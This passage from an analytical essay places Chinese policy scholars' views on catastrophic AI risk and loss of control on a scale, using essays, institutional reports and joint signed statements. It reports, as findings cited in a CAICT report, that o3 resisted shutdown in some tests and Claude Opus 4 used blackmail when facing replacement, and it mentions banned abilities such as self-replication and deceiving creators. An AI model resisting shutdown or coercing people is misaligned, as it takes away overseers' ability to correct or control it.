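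The wording has become more careful, however. MIRI's July version introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". The October version gives the quotation without that gloss. This is an improvement, because Xi spoke of measures to prevent loss of control and didn't describe how it might happen.

Some claims still go beyond the sources cited for them. The memo states that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. It cites warnings from Yao and Zeng, but its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented. The claim about Xue is defensible because he co-wrote the 2023 joint paper that warned of human extinction, but the memo doesn't mention that paper. A brief like this is useful for finding quotations, but they still need checking.

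### What tracking can prove

In a Carnegie Council podcast, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng recalled that in 2023 influential people argued that China didn't care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. A list of worried Chinese experts is good evidence against the claim that China didn't care. Zhou's essay also shows that a senior legal scholar at a state academy could publish a proposal to let the cabinet suspend dangerous AI projects.

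Tracking also helps show when views changed. In its 2023 summary, Concordia wrote that a few leading experts had voiced worries as early as 2016, and that more academics did so after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Neither of China's two top AI conferences yet had a dedicated session on the subject, but by 2023 it was being discussed in depth at one of them. Conference programmes are better evidence of change than collected quotations because the same events take place every year and anyone can check the agenda, although Concordia was involved in one of the sessions.

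Only someone who regularly reads Chinese sources can claim that a document is the first of its kind. Concordia wrote in its newsletter that a November 2025 white paper on arms control appeared to be the first from the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. Such claims are fairly safe for government documents, which are few and prominent, but riskier for scholarly work, because an earlier article in a minor journal may have gone unnoticed.

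Concordia could use its expert section to measure how often scholars discuss catastrophic risk if it gave the section rules like those of its technical database. For example, its staff could read every article on AI in ten named law and politics journals and record how many discuss catastrophic risk. Readers would then know how many ordinary articles there were for each notable one.

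## What range of positions appears when scholars are read one by one?

Until someone makes that count, reading scholars individually can at least show how far apart their positions are. Ten Chinese cases, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, range from a professor who would spread Chinese AI abroad at a loss to a lawyer who wants the cabinet to be able to halt dangerous projects. Some of the ten are prominent and others are useful mainly as contrasts, so the number of cases at each step of the scale doesn't show how common that position is among Chinese scholars. Most of the cases could reasonably be placed one step higher or lower.

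### Scholars who worry about something else

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong's 2023 article on ChatGPT, which CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World*, describes six ways in which generative AI changes national security. The first is manipulation of opinion. They argue that Western countries can train AI to produce politically biased material and combine it with automated accounts, creating a new kind of "cyber army" that smears other countries. The second is ideological infiltration. A chatbot learns about its users from their questions, so whoever controls it can tailor propaganda to each group. The other four are a widening gap between strong and weak countries, military uses, crime and unclear liability, and unemployment.

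The six do not include AI escaping its operators' control. The article contains the phrase "ChatGPT may be the end of civilization", but Huang and Yao attribute it to people who fear that reliance on chatbots will destroy critical thinking. A keyword search could easily count it as a warning of human extinction. Huang and Yao themselves recommend measures including more state support for Chinese models and sharing technology with developing countries to break up an American-led alliance. This isn't enough to place them on the scale, because omitting loss of control isn't the same as dismissing it. According to Arcesati and Creemers, Yao was a master's student and Huang is a professor of journalism and communication, which may be why the article lists manipulation of opinion first.

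Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, hopes that China will gain the power that Huang and Yao fear in American hands. In *China's AI Strategy*, he urges the government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". In another summary of his views, he calls China's outlook "centre-left accelerationism" and expects Chinese AI models to let China shape their users' values.

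Di wants AI to spread as fast as possible, so he is probably not at "priority", but his advice doesn't show which of the four lower steps he is on. Someone can want Chinese chatbots in every country and still want strict tests of the most powerful models at home. Di's use of the word "accelerationism" doesn't show his step either, because he means an ideology of development, not a view about how dangerous AI is.

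### Critics of the existential-risk story

The clearest Chinese criticism of talk about existential risk comes from Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at CISS, the institute that Fu Ying founded. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, written for the English-language state newspaper China Daily, Dong (2025) argues that countries and companies promote whichever definition of AI risk suits them. Dong says the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling them.

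This goes some way towards calling extinction talk a Western tool, but Dong treats other positions the same way, arguing that Europe stresses ethics because it is good at regulation and that China calls AI safety a "global public good" because that challenges Western dominance. Dong also writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and wants solid technical research and contingency plans whatever the definition. The article mentions "superintelligent takeover" beside mass unemployment and algorithmic discrimination without saying which is worse, so "Listed" fits best.

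Dong asks why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential, and suggests that defining the risk has become a form of competition. But poor cooperation is weak evidence that people have exaggerated the risk, because countries also fail to cooperate on dangers that nobody thinks are invented. Dong calls the dangers of nuclear weapons "stark" and "objective", yet the nuclear powers have been rivals for decades. Each country can gain by leaving restraint to others, however real the danger is.

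A second criticism appeared in a Peking University journal for international relations scholars. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) reject the idea that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. They name the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants limits on the open release of powerful models, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who drew on nuclear arms control for ways to stop an AI arms race.

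Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology, which came from secret, tightly controlled laboratories. AI depends on open collaboration and is useful only when it spreads. They liken it to solar power, which suits loose, decentralised management. They also argue that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not where it lies, whereas nobody can say in advance what the danger from AI is, a condition they call "shared ignorance" (共同无知). Countries, they say, are already governing AI through many overlapping institutions instead of one strict regime.

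They expect nuclear-style controls to turn AI into a security issue, push research into secrecy, widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and still miss the most serious dangers. They also warn that a country overwhelmingly focused on AI could miss the next important technology. "Listed" again seems the best fit, because they accept that AI could do serious harm but resist giving AI special status. "Serious but subordinate" is possible, since they want better-targeted controls.

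If "shared ignorance" means that nobody can foresee what kind of harm AI will do, then nobody can rule out extinction either. A technology that spreads as easily as solar panels would also be harder to contain if it turned out to be as dangerous as a bomb. Su and Jia show that nuclear controls might not work for AI, but that doesn't tell us how dangerous AI is.

Other Chinese writers find the nuclear comparison useful. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, draws on nuclear accidents rather than nuclear weapons. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems.

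None of these critics says that an AI catastrophe is impossible, so the "rejects" step is empty. The closest statements to dismissal come from outside the universities. China's foreign ministry called a proposed slowdown "fearmongering" in September 2026, as Lee reports, but it was attacking a policy. In *AI末日论* ("AI doomerism"), the science journalist Zhang asks whether the danger is real or a "narrative trap", but reports a debate among researchers without assuming either answer. Scholars who think the whole subject is science fiction may well exist, but they would have little reason to write a long article about it.

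### A ranking that puts data leaks above loss of control

CAICT's November 2025 report belongs at "remote" because it gave loss of control medium-to-low priority. But CAICT's method would lower the ranking of almost any unprecedented disaster.

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT scored risks on severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they do relatively little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. Loss of control ranked lower, despite being far more severe.

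Combining the same scores differently could reverse this order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak does one unit of harm and has a 90 per cent chance of happening this year, while loss of control does a million units and has a one in 10,000 chance. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives 0.9 for the leak and 100 for loss of control. The third score also lowers the ranking of new dangers. CAICT considers the technology behind artificial general intelligence immature, which is probably a large part of why it thinks loss of control is unlikely soon. The same judgment may therefore lower the ranking of loss of control twice.

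A ranking like this also requires estimates of likelihood. CAICT's January 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, says companies can hardly calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. It also describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of trials when it faced being switched off. CAICT still concentrates on risks that stop industries from adopting AI, and says governments and companies worldwide have moved the same way.

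A month later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. The additions may mean that CAICT now takes loss of control more seriously, or only that it has found ways to test for it. Either way, "remote" describes the view in the November report, which CAICT may no longer hold.

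### What a committee of experts can agree on

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 belongs at "listed", but a committee's text is poor evidence of what its members think. A committee with one member at each of the scale's five steps could unanimously approve an entry on loss of control. The member who thinks loss of control is science fiction loses little by accepting one entry in a long list, and the member who thinks it is urgent gains an official text to cite. The same is true of the framework's successor, version 3.0.

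The standards committee, TC260, published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies in the same month as the framework, and they support this placement. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and give large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most severe type of incident. According to AI Safety in China, they don't mention loss of control. If the committee had treated loss of control as a priority, it would probably have included it.

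It is also doubtful that policy scholars did much of this work. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it, and AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a government centre for testing information security. None of the five comes from a law school or an international relations institute. At the group's first meeting the chair called for anticipating frontier risks, but TC260's priorities for 2026 were subjects such as AI agents, personal data and services that imitate human companions.

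### Serious, but balanced against other goals

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at CICIR, a national security think tank, shows that a scholar can be both hostile to the United States and afraid of AI. In an autumn 2025 interview, summarised in AI Safety in China, she accused Washington of waging a "tech war" on China and of preparing for "cognitive warfare", which aims to influence what people think. She also named two global dangers: losing control over advanced AI that teaches itself, and great powers misjudging each other and sliding into a confrontation that nobody could stop.

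Li fits "serious but subordinate" because she singles out loss of control but ends by calling for a balance between security and development. She criticizes America, but she does not dismiss extinction risk as an American story.

Fu Ying made a similar connection in Paris in February 2025, speaking to foreign experts and officials. She recalled telling Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China cooperated. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she had said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". CISS also reports her saying that people in China worry about both the uses of AI and the technology itself, to which she added geopolitical interference as a third concern.

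Fu treated machines getting out of control as a real possibility, but presented it as a result of rivalry between countries. She also praised the Chinese government's attempt to balance innovation against risk, and defended open-source AI despite its dangers. This suggests classifying her position as "serious but subordinate", though "listed" would be defensible because most of her remarks were about other things. Some of her remarks described Chinese opinion in general, which may differ from her own.

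Her placement would also depend on the source. CISS writes that she found one line in the International AI Safety Report "particularly thought provoking". The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* says that she teased Bengio, who led the report, about its length and admitted that she hadn't finished it. Both accounts can be accurate, but a coder who read only the BBC's would probably place her lower.

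Xue Lan is the hardest of the ten to place, because he speaks so often. On 30 April 2026, he and Zeng Yi joined two Western AI scientists in Washington for a panel on existential risk chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. I-AIIG's summary of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), reports that all four speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and no longer distant science fiction, that current assessments may underestimate the risk, and that Cold War arms control offered parallels. On that evidence, Xue would be close to "priority" and at odds with Su and Jia.

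His own answers are more cautious. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) prints his exchanges with Sanders, in which he mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. He said that efforts to cooperate were fragmented, that technology was moving faster than governance, and that the two countries should develop safety standards and emergency protocols together. The one scenario he called "frightening" was a world in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing.

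He told Sanders that China was "trying to balance between innovation and safety", and explained agile governance, an approach he helped to develop. He argued that regulators should act quickly even if their rules have gaps, because they "can update later anyway". In June he repeated the argument to the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, saying that rules for AI cannot be comprehensive if they are to be useful. This makes sense for faulty chatbots, because regulators can correct their mistakes, but it works badly for a catastrophe, after which nobody may be able to correct the rules. Someone whose priority was preventing catastrophe would want at least some rules in place beforehand.

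Xue's emphasis also varies. In January, China Daily (2026) reported him warning of three risks, starting with malicious misuse. At the end of July, People's Daily published a conversation with Xue, soon after Xi Jinping's first known public reference to loss of control of AI (discussed in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). The conversation's headline, translated by Pekingnology, is about how to respond to AI's challenge to "human agency" (主体性). That challenge could be machines ruling people or people letting machines think for them.

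In 2026, Xue wanted emergency protocols for AI but also a balance between safety and innovation, so "serious but subordinate" best summarizes what he said that year. The main reason to consider "priority" instead is that he signed the 2023 paper that warned of human extinction.

Scholars who warn of losing control may not fear the same thing. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing, and says that authors generally use the term to mean the opposite of whatever they define as control. Someone who defines control as being able to switch a system off will see loss of control in far fewer cases than someone who defines it as being able to predict what the system does.

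Philosophical terms cause similar trouble. A Fudan University report on AI ethics connects the risk from superintelligence with 生存论, the philosophical study of human existence. The term resembles 生存风险, "existential risk", but need not refer to extinction, so a hasty translation could overstate the report's position by several steps.

### Lawyers who want an emergency brake

Among the policy scholars, Zhou Hui comes closest to "priority" in his late 2025 essay, which proposes letting the State Council suspend dangerous AI projects. He cites AI scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival, and calls the suspension power a legal "safety valve". According to AI Safety in China, he also wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

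A power to stop development puts safety first when the two conflict, which distinguishes "priority" from "serious but subordinate". But this power would not restrict development until somebody used it, and Zhou suggests it as a further measure after China has passed a general AI law. He also wants that law to promote development. "Serious but subordinate" is therefore a reasonable alternative reading of his position.

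Zhou seemed less demanding in an article published in the journal Science the same autumn. He wrote it with Zhang Linghan, who led the rival draft law, and with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They pointed out that China helps innovation by exempting research and open-source models from some rules, and suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models because of possible "extreme risks", according to AI Safety in China. A coder who read only the Science article would probably classify Zhou as "serious but subordinate". He may have compromised with his co-authors or written for a different audience.

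In early 2026 both drafting groups gave more attention to extreme risks. Zhou's colleagues at CASS published ten changes planned for the next version of their model law. One would require developers of the most general models to monitor for catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that set off further failures. Zhang's university published ten research topics and argued that AI's risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". AI Safety in China notes that the second group had invited many people who wrote the CASS draft to contribute, so the two publications are not independent evidence of alarm.

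Zhou also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law. This is one of the few statements by any of the ten about how opinion divides among their colleagues. However, he gives no numbers, and people can oppose such a law for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

Zeng Yi is an AI scientist who also works on governance. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, with contributions from about 40 experts. It warned of risks to "even human survival" and called first for agreement on which uncontrollable risks could threaten it. According to AI Safety in China, it also proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Zeng belongs at "priority". He and Zhou both want a way to stop dangerous projects,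 but Zeng starts with human survival, while Zhou raises it late in an essay about legislation.

### Do discipline and date explain the placings?

| Case | Field | Date | Audience | Best fit | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yao | Communication and security | 2023 | Chinese academics | None | None |
| Di | International relations | About 2025 | Chinese readers | None | Any step below "priority" |
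| Fu Ying | Diplomacy and security | February 2025 | Foreign experts and officials | Serious but subordinate | Listed |
| Su and Jia | International relations | Mid-2025 | Chinese academics | Listed | Serious but subordinate |
| Dong | Security | September 2025 | Foreign newspaper readers | Listed | Serious but subordinate |
| Framework 2.0 | Expert committee | September 2025 | Companies and regulators | Listed | Serious but subordinate |
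| Li Yan | Security | Autumn 2025 | Readers interested in US–China rivalry | Serious but subordinate | Listed |
| CAICT report | Government think tank | November 2025 | Companies and regulators | Remote | Listed |
| Zhou Hui | Law | Late 2025 | Chinese academics | Priority | Serious but subordinate |
| Xue Lan | Public policy | January to July 2026 | American politicians, Chinese newspaper readers | Serious but subordinate | Priority |
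| Zeng Yi (AI scientist, for comparison) | AI science | November 2025 | International experts and officials | Priority | None |

The placings are weak evidence that discipline matters. Without the two institutional texts, Zeng, and the two cases that fit no step, there are six cases. Four come from international relations and security, including both at "listed", while the lawyer and the public policy specialist are higher. If discipline made no difference and the two "listed" placings fell at random among the six, both would still land among those four 40 per cent of the time (6 of the 15 possible pairs).

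Another law article, by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University's law school, would also weaken the pattern. They argue that open-source AI doesn't urgently need regulation in China, though this could change quickly. AI Safety in China describes their main proposal as a permanent centre for assessing the risks, which puts them closest to the "remote" position.

The scale may make legal scholars look more committed than others, because it ranks people by what they want done and legal scholars usually end an article by proposing a rule. An international relations scholar who was just as frightened might end with a call for dialogue and rank lower.

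Discipline seems to have a clearer effect on which dangers and remedies scholars focus on. Zhou wants a new power for the cabinet, and Xue Lan wants faster regulation. Li Yan fears that states will misread each other. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi, the international relations dean, worries about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and notes that no binding treaty covers the danger. Even this pattern could partly reflect what each scholar was asked to write about.

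Scholars at the same institution can also hold different views. Fu Ying, Dong and Xiao Qian all work at CISS, where Xiao is deputy director. In a CISS collection, Xiao writes that who leads in AI matters less than whether the two powers can stop its risks from becoming a global crisis. This puts safety above winning the race, which Dong's article doesn't do.

The ten cases provide even less evidence about change over time. All eight that fit a step come from an 18-month period, and the only case from before 2025 doesn't mention loss of control. Following the same source over time is more informative, but doesn't reveal a simple trend. CAICT tested models for power-seeking in 2024, reported narrower results in 2025 and added loss of control to its tests in 2026. If Fu Ying's recollection is right, she was already talking in 2019 about machines gaining the upper hand.

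Properly testing whether positions differ by discipline would require many more scholars. If 60 per cent of law scholars and 40 per cent of international relations scholars were at one of the top two steps, an analyst would need to place about 95 randomly chosen scholars from each field to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

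## What can be learned from who signs public statements?

At least four policy scholars in mainland China have signed joint warnings about extreme AI risks: Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi and Liang Zheng. Signed statements are easier to interpret than essays because every signatory has endorsed the same words. But most of the Chinese signatories are AI scientists and executives, and a few people sign repeatedly.

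### Eleven signatures by four people

Some of the statements are open letters. Others come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of invited Chinese and foreign experts that end with a signed statement. Four scholars at mainland universities also helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a 25-author paper that circulated in 2023 before *Science* published it.

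The table counts people of any nationality whose listed post is at a mainland institution or company, or at a company's China branch. The figures for the open letters are minimums.

| Text | Policy scholars | Unclear | AI scientists, executives and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Not counted | Not counted | Includes Zeng Yi |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
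| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | 2 (Fu Ying, Xue Lan) | 0 | 11 |
| Science paper, May 2024 | 2 (Gao Qiqi, Xue Lan) | 0 | 2 |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | 2 (Fu Ying, Xue Lan) | 0 | 9 |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | 3 (Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi, Xue Lan) | 2 | 10 |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | 2 (Liang Zheng, Xue Lan) | 2 | 9 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Not counted | Not counted | Includes Andrew Yao |
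| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | Not counted | Not counted | Includes Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |

The seven texts with figures have 69 mainland signatures from only 36 people. Policy scholars account for 11 of the signatures: five by Xue, three by Fu, two by Gao and one by Liang. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua AI scientist and former president of the search company Baidu, signed six of the seven texts, as did Yao.

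The count of four is a minimum, because the texts without figures could add names to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The text of Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only two of the Chinese signers, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

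The total also depends on who counts as a policy scholar. Leaving out Fu, a retired diplomat, would reduce it from four to three. Including the four people in the "unclear" column would raise it to eight. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, whose staff both write policy papers and test models. The other two teach at universities in Guangzhou and Guizhou, but the list doesn't include their subjects.

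Duplicate signatories are easy to miss. The Science paper lists Qiqi Gao of East China University of Political Science and Law as an author. A year later, IDAIS listed Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) of Fudan University among its Shanghai signatories. They are evidently the same political scientist, who changed jobs, but a spreadsheet sorted by name and employer would show two people. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* even lists one person at a Canadian university twice, first as a doctoral student and then as a researcher.

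The four also come from a narrow range of institutions. All but Gao are at Tsinghua, where Liang is vice dean of Xue's institute. None of the seven lists includes a signer from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences or CICIR, although both employ scholars who have written about losing control of AI.

No mainland policy scholar is known to have signed the extinction statement. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xianyuan Zhan, all AI researchers, as signers when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the statement. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has since added others, including a research director at the company SenseTime and a computer scientist at Wuhan University. A law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong also signed, but Hong Kong has its own legal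 system and much closer academic ties to the English-speaking world than the mainland does.

### What the signers agreed to

| Text | What a signer endorses | Steps on the scale it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Listed to priority |
| Extinction statement | Making the reduction of extinction risk a global priority | Serious but subordinate, or priority |
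| IDAIS-Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Listed to priority |
| IDAIS-Beijing | Bans on developing AI with certain dangerous abilities | Serious but subordinate, or priority |
| Science paper | Far more safety research, and governments ready to halt development | Serious but subordinate, or priority |
| IDAIS-Venice | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees and research on verification | Listed to priority |
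| IDAIS-Shanghai | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines and systems that are safe by design | Serious but subordinate, or priority |
| Call for red lines | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Remote to priority |
| Superintelligence statement | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Listed to priority |
| IDAIS-London | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Listed to priority |

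The one-sentence extinction statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability or date and proposes no measures. Signers therefore reject the view that the danger only needs to be watched. They don't say whether they would accept slower growth to reduce it, which is the difference between the top two steps.

The IDAIS-Beijing statement is more specific. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signers wanted to ban developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

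By comparison, the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments for an agreement that sounds binding ("operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms"), but its organisers say they don't endorse any specific prohibition. Their examples include keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, but also banning social scoring, undisclosed chatbots and sexual images of children. A law professor who thinks AI won't escape human control for centuries could sign to support a ban on sexual images of children. Xue's and Liang's signatures on this call are therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than Xue's signature in Beijing.

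The Science paper makes the strongest demands. Bengio and colleagues warn that losing control of AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

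Even so, people who disagree about the danger can support the same plan. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. A scholar who expects powerful AI within five years would see this as an urgent restriction, but one who expects it in a hundred years could also accept it, because the strict rules would never apply in their lifetime. The design is sensible because they want policies that are politically feasible despite disagreement about timing, but it makes signatures a poor measure of how worried the signers are.

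Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would lose nothing from a ban on it. The statement's preamble also lists several concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so two signers may be trying to prevent different things.

A public discussion later that month showed how much signers of the same statement can disagree. It brought together three of the Beijing signers: Xue Lan; Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates the discussion for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zhang suggested that AI developers should perhaps spend 10 or 15 per cent of their research budgets on safety, because the technology "may also lead to human extinction".

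Xue wanted to encourage open-source AI. He argued that people who intend to do evil will always find a way, so society needs a system for stopping abuse whether or not models are open. Li treated openness mainly as a matter of business strategy. All three had just endorsed the same red lines. Despite his five signatures, Xue's remarks in 2026 fit "serious but subordinate" better than "priority".

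The most recent IDAIS text, the London statement, is mainly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The statement warns that within a year, people with very few resources will gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. Loss of control appears near the end, among broader future risks. A signature on this text is good evidence of concern about terrorists and criminals, but only modest evidence of concern about AI acting on its own.

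In February 2026, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued another statement, calling for cooperation against the misuse of biotechnology, including where AI and the life sciences meet. It doesn't add anyone to the count, because institutions issued it. The association's endorsement matters diplomatically, but it doesn't show how many of its experts worry about AI, or how much.

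### Who had the chance to sign

Only people admitted to an IDAIS meeting can sign its statement. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, started the series, and the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises it with local partners. In Beijing the partner was BAAI, and three of the 13 mainland signers came from its leadership. In Shanghai the partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and five of the 15 came from those two institutions.

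Personal ties probably also explain much of who is on the policy list. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are professors at Tsinghua, where Xue, Fu and Liang also work. If the founders had taught at Wuhan University, the policy scholars on these lists might well have come from Wuhan, even if Chinese scholars' views were the same.

This matters when someone uses the lists to show a trend. Concordia AI wrote that the Shanghai meeting reflected "a growing consensus" among leading experts on how severe extreme AI risks are, and disclosed that its chief executive had signed. The number of mainland signers rose from four at the first meeting, in Oxford, to 15 at the fourth, in Shanghai. But holding the fourth meeting in China may explain some of the increase, and all three policy scholars who signed there had already signed an earlier text. If the two CAICT officials count as policy scholars, their signatures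 are the best evidence of growth.

Fewer people control who can sign an open letter, but scholars still have to hear of it. The pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement all came from campaigns based in the United States and circulated mainly in English, so scholars who read foreign technology news or have foreign colleagues were more likely to see them. IDAIS also publishes its statements in Chinese, so language restricts who signs them less than the need for an invitation does.

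Open lists also attract people who aren't experts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines invites people "of significant standing or achievement", and its team says it reviews every submission, but the full list includes school pupils and a "Chief Self Director" of "Lechat House". The Center for AI Safety emails signers to confirm who they are. Such checks can catch an impostor, but an analyst would still need to look up each unfamiliar Chinese name to find out what that person does.

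News reports can also misidentify signers. Futurism presented Ya-Qin Zhang as a signer of the Venice statement. He attended the meeting, but IDAIS doesn't list him among the statement's signatories. This possible mistake doesn't change the count of distinct signers, since he signed several other texts.

Official attitudes also affect who signs. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes scientists presenting the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". In February 2026 China Daily ran excerpts from a conversation about the superintelligence letter between Zeng Yi and a commentator for the People's Daily. Scholars could reasonably conclude that the subject was permissible. But by September the foreign ministry had dismissed a foreign proposal for a slowdown, and a cautious lecturer might now hesitate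 before signing something similar. Lists of signatories don't show who asked a superior for permission and didn't get it.

### Why a missing name says little

Zeng Yi signed the first three IDAIS statements but not the one from Shanghai. Two months later he signed the call for red lines, and in November he led a report that warned of risks to human survival. He may have been busy the week of the Shanghai statement, so the missing signature is not good evidence that he had become less worried or had fallen out with the organisers.

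Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. He attended but didn't sign the statement, although two of his researchers did. He may have disagreed with a sentence, preferred not to commit his laboratory, or left before the text was final. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because he had proposed warning lines and red lines for AI a year earlier.

Some of the strongest Chinese warnings come from people who are on none of the IDAIS lists and signed neither the Science paper nor the call for red lines, so a missing signature does not show that someone is unconcerned. Gao Wen, the AI scientist who lectured the Politburo, wrote about human extinction in party newspapers. Zhou Hui, the lawyer who wants the cabinet to be able to suspend dangerous projects, comes closer to "priority" than any of the four policy scholars who did sign.

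People can also agree with a letter without signing it. In CLAI's poll, 155 respondents supported the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance said only that "some Chinese professionals" had signed it.

To estimate how many scholars agree with a statement from the number who signed it, an analyst would need to know how likely someone who agrees is to sign. If half of the policy scholars who shared these concerns had signed a statement, four signers would imply about eight concerned scholars. If only one in a hundred had signed, four signers would imply about 400. Nobody has measured this probability, and it must be much higher for a Tsinghua dean who knows the organisers than for a lecturer in Gansu who has never heard of them.

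### What senior signatures are worth

A signature still has an advantage over an anonymous survey answer because the signer has something to lose. Xue could lose his advisory posts if he endorsed a warning that officials thought foolish or disloyal. Someone who considered extinction a fantasy would have little reason to take that risk even once. Xue has signed five times, so it is very unlikely that he belongs at "rejects".

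Some signers risk less than this argument assumes. Co-writing a paper in Science with several Turing Award winners helps almost any academic career. Meetings with foreign laureates and senior officials bring prestige, and once a scholar has signed one statement without trouble, signing the next is less risky. Signing may even help a government that wants respected people to represent China in international discussions. A signature would be stronger evidence if the scholar had good reason to think it would annoy officials, and none of the 11 clearly meets that condition.

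The other defence is that policy doesn't depend on a majority of professors. If ministers listen to Xue and Fu, their views could matter more than those of several hundred colleagues who have never met a minister. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement of the Venice statement, contains the most direct claim of such influence. It quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he also co-founded IDAIS, and in the quotation he names no Chinese policy that changed as a result.

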